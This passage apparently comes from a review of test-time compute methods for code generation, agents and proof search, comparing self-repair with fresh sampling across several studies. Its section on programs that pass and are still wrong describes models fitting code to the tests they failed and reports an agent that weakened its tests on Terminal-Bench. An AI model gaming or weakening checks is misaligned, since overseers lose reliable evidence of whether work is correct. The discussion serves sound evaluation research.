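| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

Running the tests helped in every row. For Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, most of the gain came from the pass/fail verdict alone. For GPT-4 on TransCoder, more than two thirds of the gain came from the details of the failure. Also asking the model to explain its code changed these results by −0.2 to +2.0 points.

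The TransCoder tests also decided the final score, so a loop that stopped when they passed could not lose accuracy. MBPP is a fairer benchmark because two of the three tests stayed hidden. Chen and colleagues report that debugging can match a baseline that uses more than ten times as many samples, but they count only the initial programs, not the debugging calls.

### Search engines and interpreters

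Other tools supply facts but don't mark the answer right or wrong. In Gou, Shao and colleagues' *CRITIC* (2023), a model checks its answer with a search engine, a Python interpreter or a program that scores text for toxicity, and then revises the answer.

Search helped most on factual questions. Across three sets of these questions, three rounds of correction with search raised ChatGPT's average F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, from 62.1 to 69.8. When the model had to write its own evidence instead of searching, the average reached only 64.4. A method that searched before answering averaged 61.6, so access to a search engine does not by itself explain the gain.

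The interpreter added less on GSM8K, where ChatGPT wrote programs to solve the problems. Revision raised its score from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's output and to 77.0% without it. The output shows whether a program crashed and what it printed, but not what the answer should have been. On another set of arithmetic problems, revision lowered an older model's score from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the interpreter.

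ChatGPT produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 19.2% of prompts. Feedback from the toxicity scorer cut that share to 4.0%, but when the model judged toxicity itself, the share rose to 22.3%. The same scorer gave the feedback and measured the result, so the model may partly have learned what that scorer penalises.

Gou and colleagues also compared revision with fresh answers to the factual questions, using the correct answers to help both methods. Revision gave 4.5 more exact matches per 100 questions for one model and 3.3 more for ChatGPT. But only the revised answers drew on search results, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra facts rather than from revising.

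### Repair and fresh programs at equal cost

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with repeated sampling, using the same tests for both. In self-repair, a model wrote several programs, ran them on the tests, and wrote an explanation and a repair for each failure. The baseline wrote the same total number of programs from scratch and succeeded if any of them passed.

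The results depended on how the budget was split between writing programs and repairing them. On APPS, a set of programming problems ranging from introductory to competition level, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as the baseline when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once. It did 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and repaired each one ten times. Writing more programs at the start makes it more likely that one of them is close to correct. GPT-4's largest gain over the baseline was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only at the largest budgets.

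Counting programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations, but the researchers found the same overall trends when they counted tokens. They also found that repair and fresh sampling tend to succeed on the same problems. Both r and p are higher on easy problems, which makes it hard to predict which method will do better.

They then had a stronger model write the explanations, pairing Code Llama with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Each pair beat both the weaker model's own repairs and its fresh samples at every budget. But a user who can call the stronger model could also ask it to write the program, and a comparison with only the weaker model's output doesn't show which is the better use of money.

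In a smaller experiment, 16 people wrote feedback on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4 attempted repairs based on their feedback or its own:

| Problem difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that passed, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The tests had already detected the failures in both conditions, so the difference comes from how well GPT-4 and people diagnosed them. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. People also suggested large changes of approach somewhat more often, and seven of their comments expressed doubt, while none of GPT-4's did. Much of the work of correcting a program therefore remains after a test has detected a failure.

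### The message or the extra attempt

A retry can succeed because of the feedback or simply because it is another try. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two with a placebo. Small Qwen2.5-Coder models worked on 378 problems from an extended version of MBPP, with up to eight retries after a failure. Some retries started from the question alone. Others included the failed program with a bare notice that it was incorrect, with the test output, or with the test output and a request to diagnose the fault first. The share of problems solved, in per cent, was:

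| Model | First program | Fresh attempts | Failed program, bare notice | Failed program, test output | Failed program, test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, fresh attempts scored 18.3 points higher than a single program, while test output seems to have added 12.2 points. Fresh attempts also used about half as many output tokens as test output did. The difference between test output and the bare notice was not statistically significant for any model. At 7B, diagnosis scored slightly higher than fresh attempts, but that difference was not significant either.

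When the models could see their failed program, they tended to copy it. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Adding solved examples from other problems made no significant difference, so long prompts alone don't explain the losses. The weakest model, a DeepSeek-Coder model that solved 20.1% of the problems at first, lost the most from seeing a failed program, at 13.8 points. The strongest, Qwen 7B, lost 1.9 points. Verma suggests that a better model's failures are better starting points.

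Test output can still offset the harm of seeing the failed program. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) studied 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs from a small model had passed the public tests. Each method then got four more attempts, and successful programs also had to pass hidden tests. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Calculating from the reported differences, showing the model only the failed program solved 8, and adding generic text formatted like test results solved 11. Adding the real results solved 26, matching fresh attempts. The advantage of real results over generic text reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not carry over to other problems.

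Stronger models make more use of error messages. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave error messages to seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for up to four repairs. All of them improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong result. These are harder to fix because the model has to work out what is wrong with the logic, whereas the error message for an undefined name identifies the problem.

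These gains are over a first attempt, and the same tests triggered the repairs and decided the score. Arimbur also reports that repair does better relative to fresh sampling as models become more capable. But the repairs ran at temperature 0, where a fresh attempt would mostly repeat the first one, so that comparison can't use the same sampling settings for both methods.

### Feedback from the hidden tests

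The test-feedback experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that the quality of the tests matters a great deal. In their chains of LiveCodeBench programs, the model received a failing input, its program's output and the expected output. When this feedback came only from public tests, the chains did worse than separate attempts. Some chains ended as soon as the program passed those tests, even if it was still wrong, and others kept failing the same test.

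The researchers then added errors from the hidden tests, so that every wrong program came with a reason for its failure. The chains then did as well as separate attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion one. The improvement was clearest on medium-difficulty problems. On hard problems, separate attempts still did better for all three models.

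No user could run the second version, because it relies on the hidden tests that define a correct program. Like an oracle label, these tests show whether a program is correct, so the loop can stop as soon as one passes. They also provide a counterexample when a program fails. Gu and colleagues included this version only to see the full potential of chains. The separate attempts also had the hidden tests to choose among finished programs, but no error messages to learn from. Even with the error messages, the chains only matched the separate attempts.

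### Agents that act and observe

An agent gets feedback within a single attempt, because it can run a command, read the result and change course. So *SWE-Master* (2026), a study of software agents, defines sequential scaling as allowing more turns, and parallel scaling as making several complete attempts and having a verifier choose among them. Asking an agent to review its work as a further step may do more harm than good, as it did in the SELF-POT workflows.

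*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, tested when such reviews help. GPT-4.1 answered 165 questions from GAIA, which involve web searches and files. A verifier model scored each step, and a low score could trigger a reflection on the work so far:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 55.8% |
| Reflection at every step | 55.2% |
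| Reflection after scores below 8 | 53.3% |
| Reflection after scores below 5 | 52.1% |
| Reflection after scores below 2 | 56.4% |
| Best of four attempts | 63.0% |

The team concludes that an agent needs to know when to reflect. The evidence is weak, since the best schedule answered one more question than no reflection and the constant schedule answered one fewer. Best-of-four answered 12 more, but required four full attempts. Its gain also depended on how the final answer was selected. A model that compared all four results reached 63.0%, while a vote reached 56.8%.

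A 2026 experiment on stronger agents gives the best evidence that outside feedback can reverse the order of the two methods. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method got five attempts. In a chain, the agent read a summary of its previous attempt before starting again. The averages over the three models, in per cent, were:

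| Information about earlier attempts | One attempt | Five separate attempts | Chain of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test results | 68.2 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Pass or fail | 67.6 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

Without test results, the model chose one of its separate attempts, while the chain returned its last attempt. With test results, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. The chain then solved more tasks than separate attempts did for all three models, by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. With ten attempts, Opus solved 93.1% of tasks in a chain and 88.7% in separate attempts.

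An agent can learn facts about its surroundings from failed attempts, which may be why chains did better here than on programming puzzles. In a related method that rewrites the agent's instructions between attempts, one agent installed the wrong version of a program and ran out of time rebuilding it. Later instructions included the right version, which a separate attempt would have had to rediscover, and the third attempt passed.

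The lead in the second row is another upper bound, because the tests that reported pass or fail also set the score. The lead amounts to four or five tasks per model, averaged over two runs. Wang and colleagues report a "pass@1" figure on which separate attempts lead by 82.0% to 76.9%, but the figure for separate attempts is calculated after the tests have chosen among them. The experiment also doesn't show how often the chain contained a correct attempt when the agent had no test results, so it can't separate better guidance from better selection.

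Letting an agent keep notes and write its own tools can also help. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 when it could only keep playing. It scored 59.3 when it could also keep notes, and 77.5 with both notes and tools it wrote itself, such as one that compares successive images. These games give continuous feedback, but the study didn't compare long runs with several separate ones.

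Newer coding systems combine the approaches. In *TEX* (2026), agents that write software tests share the results of running their different candidates. *Opera* (2026) adds a critic that reviews a coding attempt in progress, and it also checks the critic's advice because model-written reviews can be unreliable.

### Programs that pass and are still wrong

Some wrong programs pass incomplete tests whether the model uses parallel sampling or self-revision, but a model that revises can also change its program to pass the test it failed without solving the task.

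Suppose 30% of fresh programs are correct, and another 14% are wrong but pass the public tests. Then 44% pass, and 68% of those are correct. Now suppose that, after seeing the failing input and its expected output, the model writes a correct program 35% of the time and a wrong one that passes 30% of the time. Then 65% pass, but only 54% of those are correct. The pass rate is 21 points higher, while the share of correct programs is only 5 points higher, so judging by the public tests alone would overstate the improvement.

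An agent with access to the tests can also change them. In one of the Terminal-Bench attempts that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent weakened the tests after they showed behaviour it hadn't expected. The next version of its instructions included a rule against weakening tests.

Holding some tests back for the final choice reduces this risk, because the model can't write code to fit inputs it hasn't seen. More varied tests, such as those Gu and colleagues had Gemini write, also help, although a generated test can contain a wrong expected output.

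### Proof checkers and model judges in mathematics

A formal proof checker such as Lean can catch errors that incomplete tests miss, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Working on a few examples is not enough. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. If someone leaves out a condition, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

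A generator and Lean can work in a loop:

1. The model writes a formal proof or part of one.
2. Lean checks it and reports the first step that fails, along with what remains to be proved at that point.
3. The program keeps the valid steps and asks the model for a new continuation, or samples a different proof from the start.
4. The loop ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out.

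DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 system, uses a proof assistant's feedback as the reward for reinforcement learning during training, and to guide a Monte Carlo tree search when it looks for a proof. The search combines the two basic methods, since each branch builds on earlier steps while different branches explore alternatives.

Lean's error messages reliably show where a proof fails, but not how to find a better approach. A proof may fail at its tenth step because its strategy could never have worked, in which case trying to repair that step wastes compute. A programmer who sees a wrong output but not its cause has the same problem.

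Model-based verifiers, such as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, so they can work on problems that nobody has translated into Lean. They can also point out that an argument overlooks a case or assumes its conclusion. However, they sometimes accept faulty proofs. If a verifier randomly misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, five independent checks will all miss it about 0.2% of the time. But if it misses the flaw because the argument is beyond its abilities, all five checks may miss it, and the loop will then stop at a wrong proof.
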